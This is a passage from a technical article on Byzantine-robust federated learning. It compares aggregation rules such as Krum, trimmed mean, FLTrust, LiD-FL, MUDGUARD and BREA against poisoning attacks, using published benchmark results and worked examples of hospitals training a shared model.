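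The second, *inner-product manipulation* (IPM), reverses the honest average. A strong version multiplies the reversed average by a large number to overturn the plain average. A mild version shrinks the reversed average, which hardly hurts the plain average but can defeat a robust rule.

Suppose the fifteen honest hospitals' values for one parameter are normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the five Byzantine hospitals each send −0.05. The average of all twenty is about 0.06, so a model updated with the average moves in the right direction, only more slowly. But typically about seven of the honest values are below −0.05, so the five Byzantine values take places 8 to 12 in the sorted list. The median, which is the average of the tenth and eleventh values, is then −0.05. A model updated with the median moves in the wrong direction, even though three-quarters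 of the hospitals are honest and the Byzantine values are among the least extreme.

### Five attackers among twenty clients

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested eight robust schemes and the plain average against these attacks. As in the hospital example, five of the twenty clients were Byzantine and every client took part in every round. They trained a small two-layer network on MNIST and a compact image transformer on CIFAR-10.

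Besides familiar rules, they tested Clustering and their own ClippedClustering. Clustering divides the updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. ClippedClustering does the same after shortening any unusually long updates. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for most of the schemes on CIFAR-10, with IID data and FedSGD.

| Rule | No attack | Noise | Sign flipping | Label flipping | ALIE | Mild IPM |
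|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.4 | 10.0 | 57.6 | 75.9 | 10.0 | 81.2 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 60.3 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 10.0 | 58.2 |
| Geometric median | 63.3 | 22.6 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 26.2 | 59.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.8 | 10.0 | 68.8 | 59.6 | 10.0 | 44.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1 | 16.3 | 68.5 | 54.6 | 10.0 | 51.3 |
| Centered clipping | 82.2 | 10.0 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 38.8 | 81.2 |
| Clustering | 81.8 | 10.0 | 61.9 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
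| ClippedClustering | 81.6 | 73.9 | 77.9 | 79.2 | 10.0 | 80.3 |

Every scheme fell below 40% accuracy under at least one attack. ALIE did the most damage, reducing the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and ClippedClustering to the accuracy of random guessing. Clustering without the clipping step withstood ALIE but failed under noise, so clipping seems to have fixed the weakness to noise but introduced one to ALIE.

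The collapse of the median and the trimmed mean at 25% is consistent with the theorems about them. The condition in Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median cannot hold with twenty clients, and their error bound for the trimmed mean grows with the number of parameters. But someone who knew only that both rules tolerate "up to one half" would not have expected a ratio of 25% to reduce the model to chance accuracy.

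The same attack at the same ratio was nearly harmless in other settings. With FedAvg instead of FedSGD, the trimmed mean reached 77.7% under ALIE, and on MNIST with FedSGD it reached 96.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that when clients take many local steps, here 50 per round, their updates differ less, which leaves ALIE less variation to exploit. They found that honest updates were most similar in direction under FedAvg with IID data, whereas under FedSGD many pairs pointed in partly opposite directions.

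Larger batches also reduce the variation. Li and colleagues repeated the ALIE test with batches of 64, 128, 512 and 2,500 images, the last being all of a client's data. Several schemes improved, but only ClippedClustering reached acceptable accuracy, and the largest batches need far more computation.

With strongly non-IID data, some rules failed even without attackers. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, Krum and the coordinate-wise median both scored 10.0% and the geometric median 17.1%, while the plain average reached 81.2%. The empirical breakdown fraction of Krum and the coordinate-wise median is therefore zero in this setting, compared with roughly one quarter in the experiment where each client had images of a single digit.

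The trimmed mean's higher accuracy without attackers, 81.0%, is probably misleading. In all four MNIST settings without attackers, the trimmed mean matches the plain average's accuracy to two decimal places, which suggests that the server knew there were no attackers and trimmed nothing. With five attackers, the trimmed mean scored 10.0% on non-IID CIFAR-10 under every attack.

Adding attackers to a test can make an aggregation rule more accurate. On non-IID MNIST with FedAvg, Krum scored 73.1% without attackers and 96.4% under ALIE. The likely reason is that Krum adopts a single client's update, which is a poor substitute for the average when clients differ. An ALIE update is the honest average plus a small shift, so when Krum selected one, that update may have summarized the honest clients better than any of their own updates could.

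Li and colleagues also varied the ratio of attackers, using IID CIFAR-10 data and FedAvg. Under mild IPM, a single attacker among the twenty clients (5%) reduced the accuracy of Krum and the geometric median by about ten percentage points. The median, the trimmed mean and ClippedClustering were more robust, especially at low ratios. Centered clipping and Clustering were vulnerable to noise, sign flipping and strong IPM at 5%.

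The result for centered clipping is surprising, since 5% is well below the 15% that Li and colleagues give as its theoretical limit. A poor choice of clipping length may explain it. On MNIST with IID data and FedSGD, the accuracies of centered clipping and the plain average are identical or differ by 0.01 points in five of the seven columns of results. If the clipping length was so large that the server hardly ever shortened an update, these experiments mostly tested the plain average.

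ClippedClustering withstood more of the standard attacks than any other scheme, so Li and colleagues designed an attack against it. The attackers' updates stay just close enough to the larger group of updates to be averaged with it, while pointing as far as possible from the right direction. With IID data and FedSGD, 15% attackers did little harm, but above 25% the training loss fluctuated or rose. With non-IID data, training diverged at 15%.

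### Newer defences and larger tests

The *Blades* study consisted of about 1,500 training runs with 0% to 40% malicious clients. There were 60 clients for the two image datasets and 30 for the third, which contains smartphone recordings of people's movements. The tests included newer defences such as DnC ("divide and conquer"), which finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates farthest out along it. The original evaluations of DnC and SignGuard claimed robustness to several attacks with up to 20% malicious clients, but used only FedSGD. When Li and colleagues switched to FedAvg in *Blades*, DnC failed against sign flipping with 5% attackers on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

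Sign flipping had little effect on any of the six defences in that study when clients used FedSGD on the same images, even with 30% attackers. With FedAvg, 15% attackers were enough to disrupt four of the six. ALIE did more damage with FedSGD than with FedAvg. A published ratio from FedSGD experiments may therefore be too high or too low for a deployment that uses FedAvg, depending on the attack.

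Protecting privacy can also lower the fraction of attackers at which training fails. Clients sometimes add random noise to their updates so that nobody can reconstruct their data, but this noise also makes malicious updates harder to detect. At the strongest privacy setting that *Blades* describes, 10% attackers reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing under all six defences. With very little privacy noise, accuracy was about the same as with none. This conflict between privacy and robustness is serious for hospitals, which adopt federated learning mainly to protect privacy.

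In a 2026 conference paper, Parsa and colleagues tested a dozen schemes against five attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent under the ALIE attack on moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data. "Learned weights" is their own method.

| Rule | 10% attackers | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 74.3 | 73.5 | 64.0 | 44.7 |
| Centered clipping | 74.1 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 42.5 |
| Learned weights | 74.2 | 72.0 | 60.9 | 41.6 |
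| Trimmed mean | 74.7 | 69.0 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.0 | 58.6 | 43.5 | 21.4 |
| Bulyan | 73.5 | 50.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 65.4 | 45.0 | 28.7 | 10.0 |

With 200 clients, Bulyan's tolerance condition allows 49 attackers and Krum's allows 98. An attacker fraction of 20%, or 40 attackers, is well within both limits, yet Bulyan's accuracy is 23 percentage points lower than at 10%, and Krum's is 20 points lower. Bulyan's accuracy falls a long way before its theoretical limit of 24.5% and continues to fall beyond it, with no abrupt change at the limit itself.

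Even the plain average, which has no defence, beats the learned weights at all four ratios, and it does so with strongly non-IID data too. Parsa and colleagues fairly describe their method as on a par with the strongest alternatives under this attack, but they don't point out that one of these alternatives is the undefended average. Averaging is still not safe against ALIE, which reduced the plain average to chance accuracy in Li and colleagues' test on IID CIFAR-10 data with FedSGD.

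The learned weights do much better under other attacks. Under the inverse-gradient attack with 40% attackers, they reached 70.3% accuracy on the same data, compared with 66.0% for Bulyan, 42.9% for the median and 10.0% for the plain average. Under a backdoor attack at the same ratio, they reached 70.1% and Bulyan reached 30.9%. The plain average scored 69.7% under that attack, but these figures measure overall accuracy, which a successful backdoor barely changes.

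Yue and colleagues similarly concluded that no rule is best, after tests with 30 clients, non-IID data and three tasks. Centered clipping failed completely on all three tasks under an attack that exploits momentum, which centered clipping relies on. Defences that resisted attacks on overall accuracy were sometimes vulnerable to backdoors.

Experiments have also tested two groups of attackers using different methods at once. FreqFed withstood a backdoor attack and IPM separately but failed when half the attackers used one and half used the other, because the mixture disrupted its clustering step. Another defence, however, did better against some combinations than against the backdoor attack alone.

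Since each defence has its own weakness, Yue and colleagues combined several. In one version, the server keeps 100 labelled examples, tests each rule's result on them in every round, and uses the one with the lowest error. The other version needs no labelled examples and feeds the results of several rules into a final rule. Both versions kept the average loss of accuracy across the attacks well below ten percentage points, even at high ratios. Yue and colleagues then devised an attack that did 5–15% more damage than existing ones, so the combined defences are not safe either.

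### Averaging under label poisoning

The plain average can also be a good choice when attackers only change the labels of their training data. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, Li and colleagues found that it reached 68.0% accuracy under label flipping with five attackers among twenty clients, the highest of any scheme they tested. ClippedClustering reached 64.5%, while Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all scored 10.0%.

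A label-flipping client runs the ordinary training software, so its update is wrong but usually not much larger than an honest one. In the rare disease example, suppose the five honest hospitals that treat the disease send 3, the ten that never see it send 0, and the five Byzantine hospitals, with swapped labels, send −1. The honest average is 1. The average of all twenty values is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5, which is too small but has the right sign. The median is still 0, so a model trained with it learns nothing about the disease. In this case, the bias from the poisoned data is smaller than the error from ignoring honest hospitals with unusual patients.

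This advantage is not universal. On non-IID MNIST with FedAvg, the plain average scored 87.0% under label flipping, while the trimmed mean scored 93.0% and ClippedClustering 94.7%. In Parsa and colleagues' experiments on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 40% label-flipping clients, the plain average (41.2%) also scored below the trimmed mean (43.5%), the median (44.9%), Bulyan (53.6%) and the learned weights (58.9%). Krum scored far lower than all of them, at 16.0%.

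Averaging is therefore a reasonable choice if the clients' data differ a lot, there are few attackers, and none of them can alter the software. The last condition is the hardest to check, and averaging offers no protection if even one attacker does alter the software.

### Realistic ratios

Most of these tests make 5% to 40% of clients attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that real systems face far fewer. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the argument, hacking and controlling many devices at once is so expensive that the compromised share of genuine clients is usually tiny, for example 0.01%, and has very little effect on the model.

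In a system with a million phones, 0.01% attackers means 100 phones. If the server samples 1,000 phones per round, about 90% of rounds contain no attacker, and most of the others contain one. A test with 10% attackers uses a ratio a thousand times as high. But a low ratio protects the model only if the server also limits what one client can do.

Yue and colleagues note that many published attacks assume detailed knowledge of the honest updates or the server's rule, and that some researchers therefore consider the danger overstated. In Li and colleagues' tests, ALIE and IPM both use the honest clients' actual updates, which someone who has hacked 100 phones would not normally see.

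Cao and Gong, whose work Li and colleagues also describe, replied to the argument about cost by pointing out that attackers can add fake clients instead of hacking real ones. Against a million honest phones, an attacker would need about 52,600 fake clients to make up 5% of the total and 250,000 to make up 20%. If each honest phone takes part in only a tenth of the rounds and the fake clients are always available, 25,000 fake clients would make up 20% of a round on average, unless the server detects them. The cost of coordinating hacked phones is not a reliable protection either, since Mouri and colleagues showed in 2026 that compromised clients can do serious harm without coordinating.

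A ratio as low as 0.01% is impossible in a small group of institutions. Among twenty hospitals, an attacker who breaks into just one already controls 5%. A hospital is probably much harder to break into than a phone, but the attacker needs only the one with the weakest security.

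## Published maxima of one half and above

Some schemes have published maxima of 60% or 90% Byzantine clients, shares that an attacker might reach by registering fake clients. These maxima are consistent with the one-half limit if the server has trusted data, can return several models, or faces attackers who cannot fully imitate honest clients. Other high figures come from work on privacy, where tolerance of "collusion" does not refer to corrupted updates.

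### Checking updates against trusted data

A server with even a small trusted dataset can evaluate each update separately, so it doesn't matter how many clients agree with each other. In each round of FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2021), the server trains the current model on its own data to obtain a reference update. The server then weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the reference, as Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025) explain in *LiD-FL*. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. FLTrust replaces negative similarities with 0 and rescales every update to the length of the reference, so a client cannot gain influence by sending a longer update.

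Suppose twelve of the twenty hospitals are Byzantine and the model has two parameters. The reference update is (2, 0), the eight honest hospitals send (2, 1), and the Byzantine hospitals send (−20, −10). The honest updates have a similarity of 0.89 to the reference and the Byzantine updates have a similarity of −0.89, so the server ignores the Byzantine updates. The result is the honest update shortened to a length of 2, or about (1.8, 0.9).

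But suppose the second parameter concerns the rare disease, and the reference update is 0 for that parameter because the server's dataset contains no cases of it. The Byzantine hospitals could then send (1, −1), which has a similarity of 0.71. The weighted average of all twenty updates would be about (1.59, −0.36). The model would still improve on common diseases but get worse on the rare one. An unrepresentative server dataset can also exclude honest clients. A clinic that treats only the rare disease might send (0, 3), which has a similarity of 0, so the server would give it no weight.

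Zeno++ (2020) uses trusted data for a loss test instead. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the server as calculating the loss of each client's model on the trusted data and treating the client as honest only if the result meets a preset threshold. For example, if the current model's loss is 0.60, the server might require a drop of at least 0.02. An update that lowers the loss to 0.55 would pass and one that raises it to 0.90 would fail, regardless of how many clients sent it. As in FLTrust, cases missing from the trusted data cause problems. An honest update that improves only the rare disease parameter would leave the loss at 0.60 and fail, while a Byzantine client could add a harmful change in that parameter to an update that helps elsewhere.

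Wang and colleagues tested both methods on MNIST digits, in versions that run inside EIFFeL, a system that keeps updates private. With up to 90% malicious clients, both stayed close to 97% accuracy, which is what honest clients achieve on their own. Most of the other methods dropped abruptly at around 50%. (The same paper warns that EIFFeL's accuracy could fall to guessing once half the clients are malicious, but these two versions did not behave that way.)

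Wang and colleagues say that both methods need trusted data with the same distribution as the clients' data, and that collecting it would violate the clients' privacy. The privacy objection seems too strong, since some patients might agree to share their records. But those patients may not be typical, and Liu, Shan and colleagues point out that a representative dataset can be hard to gather.

A server with trusted data could train on that data alone, even if all twenty hospitals were Byzantine. A claim to tolerate 90% Byzantine clients is therefore interesting only if the final model is better than one the server could have trained without them.

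### A list with at least one good model

A server without trusted data can still tolerate a malicious majority if it may return several models. This approach, called *list-decodable learning*, takes its name from error-correcting codes, where a decoder that cannot recover a badly damaged message may still narrow it down to a few candidates. If a fraction γ of the data is valid, the goal is to return a list that contains at least one correct answer and whose length depends only on γ.

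With an honest fraction of 1/4, the list may need at least four models. Suppose that only five of the twenty hospitals are honest and the model has one parameter. The fifteen Byzantine hospitals split into three groups of five, and each group behaves exactly like honest hospitals with different patients. The server sees four groups, whose data favour the values 0, 10, 20 and 30, and any of them could be the honest one. If a useful model has to be within 4 of the right value, no model can be useful for two groups, so a list of three models leaves out at least one group, which may be the honest one.

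Liu, Shan and colleagues designed LiD-FL to build such a list by voting. The server keeps a list of q models. In each round, it sends a randomly chosen model to a randomly chosen client, which trains the model and returns an update. The server adds the updated model to the list and sends all q + 1 candidates to every client. Honest clients vote for the candidate with the lowest loss on their own data, while Byzantine clients vote as they like. The server then discards the candidate with the fewest votes.

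With five honest hospitals and q = 4, there are five candidates. If the honest hospitals agree, their candidate gets five votes. To keep it from beating any rival, the attackers would have to give each of the other four candidates at least five votes, which takes 20 votes, and they have only 15. With q = 3, there are three rivals, so 15 votes are enough to create a four-way tie, and the server might discard the honest hospitals' choice. In general, q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down, so the server has to know a lower limit on the honest fraction. If that limit is above one half, a single model is enough.

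The theorem for LiD-FL assumes IID data and bowl-shaped loss functions whose curvature lies between μ and L. Let δ bound the chance that a vote eliminates the best candidate when it is clearly better than the others. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δT, the list contains a model whose expected excess loss is at most

e^(−μγ(1 − δ)T/(Lq)) × (initial excess loss) + ε

For small δ, the remaining error ε is about (q/γ) × (4ηL + σ²)/(2μ). Here σ² is the variance of a client's gradient, and η is the margin within which a client can usually estimate a model's loss.

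A round is useful only if the server picks the best of its q models and then an honest client, which happens with probability γ/q. With γ = 1/4 and q = 4, this probability is 1/16, so the first term takes about sixteen times as many rounds to shrink by a given factor as it would with a single model and only honest clients, and ε is sixteen times as large.

The guarantee also requires enough clients, because an honest client may misjudge the candidates and vote for the wrong one. Suppose that γ = 1/4, q = 4, each loss estimate has a 99% chance of being accurate, and the chance of failure over 2,000 rounds must be at most 5%. The theorem's formula then gives a minimum of 141 clients. But the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a vote count is likely to fall below its expected value, and omits a square in the next step. Restoring the square raises the requirement to about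 930 clients. Lengthening the list to eight models would reduce it to about 100.

The server cannot tell which model on the final list is the good one. Liu, Shan and colleagues leave the choice to the clients, who can test each model on their own data. A hospital with plenty of varied records could do this well, but one with few records might choose badly. Such a hospital should also compare the listed models with one it has trained alone, to know whether federated training was worthwhile.

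In experiments, LiD-FL worked well with a Byzantine majority. In one set of tests, 35 clients, 21 of them (60%) Byzantine, trained a neural network on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes. LiD-FL reached 71% to 73% accuracy under six attacks. Under five of them, the four competing rules, which included the plain average and both medians, all stayed at or below 33%. Their failure is unsurprising because the Byzantine share was above the one-half limit. Under the sixth attack, random noise, an average of length-limited updates did better than LiD-FL, reaching 78%.

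Those accuracies are the highest averages that Liu, Shan and colleagues found when they tested every model on the list with all the clients' test data. In a real deployment, the server could not select the best model this way, because Byzantine clients could lie about their test results.

Byzantine clients can also attack the voting. In most tests, they voted for the model with the highest loss. When they instead voted at random among all candidates except the best, LiD-FL usually did about as well, but its accuracy under the ALIE attack fell from 72% to 60%.

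Non-IID data could weaken the scheme further. The argument for q = 4 holds only if all five honest hospitals vote for the same candidate. If three prefer a model that handles common diseases well and two prefer one that recognizes the rare disease, the attackers' 15 votes can put both models in the bottom two places. Liu, Shan and colleagues leave non-IID data to future work.

### A separate model for each cluster

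MUDGUARD also produces several models, but its servers decide which model each client receives. They compare every pair of updates using a cosine similarity adjusted for each update's mean. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups clients with similar results. The servers average the updates in each cluster and return the average only to that cluster's clients. If ten hospitals' data favour 0 and the other ten favour 10, each group can get its own model without anyone having to decide which group is honest.

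This works only if malicious and honest updates end up in different clusters. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that clients carrying out a poisoning attack will not join a cluster with honest ones if both kinds of update follow a normal distribution and the clustering distance is below √2. But a Byzantine client can send anything, so its updates need not follow a normal distribution. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that honest clients will be grouped together. A hospital with unusual patients, for example, might end up alone in a cluster and gain nothing from federated learning.

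The clustering made mistakes even though the tests used a distance of 1, below the theorem's limit. Wang and colleagues measured how often it classified each kind of client correctly when 60% of clients were malicious. On MNIST, the two rates were 96% and 100% when attackers sent random noise, and 86% and 88% under an edge-case attack, a backdoor attack that uses unusual but genuine images with the wrong labels. Wang and colleagues say most mistakes happen early in training, before honest and malicious updates have moved apart.

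The servers take a plain average within each cluster, which offers no protection against attackers who get into it. Suppose that two honest hospitals send 1 and eighteen Byzantine hospitals send 0.8. If the clustering puts them all in one group, the average is 0.82, close to the attackers' value. An error of this size may be harmless in one parameter, but ALIE makes similarly small shifts across all the parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not test against it. DBSCAN can also link distant points through a chain of near neighbours, so colluding attackers might be able to join an honest cluster to a malicious one by placing updates between them.

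The tests included an adaptive backdoor attack, in which the attacker tries to keep malicious updates close to honest ones. The attacker can choose how to weight this resemblance against the backdoor. Malicious clients could join the honest cluster when resemblance had a high weight, but they did little harm. The clustering separated them when the backdoor had a high weight. In both cases, the backdoor hardly ever worked in the honest clients' model.

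With 100 clients, 90 of them malicious, the honest clients' model reached between 93.7% and 97.1% accuracy on MNIST under seven attacks, compared with 96.9% when training with only the honest clients. But the edge-case attack succeeded 9.3% of the time, above the range of 0% to 5% in the paper's abstract.

*MUDGUARD* also contains a formal security proof, which covers the cryptography that hides clients' updates and lets clients check that the servers have added them up correctly. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude protection against harmful updates from the proof, because a malicious client can follow every cryptographic step and still submit a bad update. The proof therefore does not establish that the scheme tolerates a malicious majority of clients, and the figure of 90% comes from tests. The proof also requires most servers to be honest, so "malicious majority" refers only to the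 clients.

### Collusion against privacy

The clients' updates can reveal a lot about the training data. *Secure aggregation* protects the updates by letting the server learn their sum without seeing any single one. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three hospitals have the updates 5, 7 and 3. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 10, and the second and third share 25. The first hospital sends 5 + 40 + 10 = 55, the second sends 7 − 40 + 25 = −8, and the third sends 3 − 10 − 25 = −32. The server learns little from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 15, the sum of the three updates.

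Clients that collude in the privacy sense, by sharing their updates with the server, can still expose an honest client's update. If three hospitals' updates sum to 15, and the second and third tell the server that theirs are 7 and 3, the server can subtract these and learn that the first hospital's update is 5. No scheme that reveals the exact sum can prevent this when all but one client collude, so it can tolerate at most N − 2 colluders among N clients. The colluders can then learn only the sum of the two honest clients' updates.

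Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, reach this limit even if the server also colludes. With 20 hospitals, their scheme tolerates collusion among 18, or 90%. But they assume that every client is "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol and only tries to learn more than it should. The scheme tolerates no Byzantine clients, because the server still computes a weighted average and a single Byzantine hospital can dictate the result, at least within the range of numbers that the encryption allows.

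Byrd and colleagues consider one more colluder, n − 1 among n clients, which is possible because the server no longer learns the exact sum. Each client receives two encrypted noise terms from every other client and secretly adds one from each pair to its update. The colluders don't know which terms the remaining client chose, so they cannot subtract the noise exactly. This method also protects a client's privacy but does not stop a client from sending a false update.

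Secure aggregation can make Byzantine clients more dangerous, because a random mask makes an extreme update look like any other message. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all depend on comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Separate limits for privacy and robustness

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) combines Byzantine robustness with privacy. Its scheme, BREA, lets the server run MultiKrum without seeing the clients' updates. BREA has separate limits on the number of clients that pool information (T), the number that are Byzantine (A) and the number that drop out (D).

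Each client hides its update as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree T, and gives every client the polynomial's value at a different point. Any T of these values reveal nothing about the update, while T + 1 determine it. Each client then uses the values it receives to calculate a squared distance for every pair of updates, and sends the results to the server. The server can use these results to work out the true distances between updates, which are all that MultiKrum needs. MultiKrum selects m clients, and the clients help the server recover only the sum of those m updates.

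BREA's guarantees require

N ≥ 2A + 1 + max{m + 2, D + 2T}

The first term in the maximum comes from MultiKrum, which needs N to be at least 2A + m + 3. The second comes from recovering the distances. Squaring doubles the polynomial's degree to 2T, so the server needs 2T + 1 correct values. It also needs two additional values for each false one, and up to D clients may send nothing. This gives N ≥ 2A + 1 + D + 2T.

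With N = 1,000 clients, T = 100 and D = 200, D + 2T is 400. If the server selects at most 398 updates, the condition becomes 1,000 ≥ 2A + 401, so A can be at most 299, or 29.9% of clients. Selecting 399 updates gives the same limit after rounding. If the server averages 600 updates, m + 2 is 602 and A can be at most 198.

The next table shows how the limit on Byzantine clients changes with the other two limits.

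| Privacy colluders T | Dropouts D | Largest A for N = 1,000 | Largest m at that A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 399 (39.9%) | 199 |
| 100 | 200 | 299 (29.9%) | 399 |
| 100 | 400 | 199 (19.9%) | 599 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 (19.9%) | 599 |
| 300 | 200 | 99 (9.9%) | 799 |

Protecting against one more privacy colluder or allowing for two more dropouts reduces the number of Byzantine clients BREA can tolerate by one. A figure of 29.9% for BREA therefore can't be interpreted without the number of colluders (T) and dropouts (D).

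A single attacker who controls all the Byzantine clients could also pool the values they have received. With A = 299 and T = 100, the robustness guarantee would still hold against the attacker's false updates, but 101 of the 299 clients would be enough to reconstruct every honest client's update. To protect privacy against the same attacker, T must be at least A. With 200 dropouts, the condition then becomes 1,000 ≥ 4A + 201, so A can be at most 199, and the maximum share of Byzantine clients falls from 29.9% to 19.9%.

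BREA also inherits the noise condition in Krum's original theorem, which requires the gradient to be longer than η·√d·σ. For N = 1,000 and A = 299, η is about 562, compared with 11.6 for twenty hospitals, five of them Byzantine. In a model with a million parameters, the gradient's length would have to be more than 562,000 times the typical error in one parameter.

Taken literally, the convergence theorem for BREA assumes that this condition holds for every possible model. BREA rounds the updates, and the theorem treats the rounding as noise that never disappears, so the condition requires the gradient to stay above a fixed length. It therefore cannot hold for every model if the gradient shrinks to zero, as the theorem concludes. A safer reading is that training makes progress until the gradient is about as long as the condition requires, as in Blanchard and colleagues' analysis of Krum.

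So and colleagues tested BREA on MNIST with 40 clients, 12 of them (30%) Byzantine, and set T to 7 and m to 13. Twelve is the most Byzantine clients the inequality allows with these settings, since 2 × 12 + 1 + 15 = 40, and it leaves room for only one dropout. With IID data, BREA did about as well as ordinary federated averaging without attackers. But the Byzantine clients sent random vectors, which MultiKrum can easily exclude, so the test provides little evidence about subtler attacks at 30%.

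BREA's privacy guarantee does not cover clients who collude with the server. *ByzSecAgg* does cover this case for up to T clients, although the server still learns the distances between updates. It also reduces the amount of data that clients have to exchange. Each client cuts its update into K pieces and hides them all in one polynomial, so the values it sends to other clients are shorter. The price is a further restriction:

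K ≤ (N − D + 1)/2 − A − T

With N = 1,000, T = 100, D = 200 and A = 299, the right-hand side is 1.5, so K must be 1 and clients exchange as much data as in BREA. If A is 200 instead, K can be as high as 100. For a model with a million parameters, each client then sends about 1/47 as much data, not counting the short messages that let clients check each other's values. An operator whose clients cannot send the extra data may therefore have to accept a lower limit on Byzantine clients than the scheme could provide.
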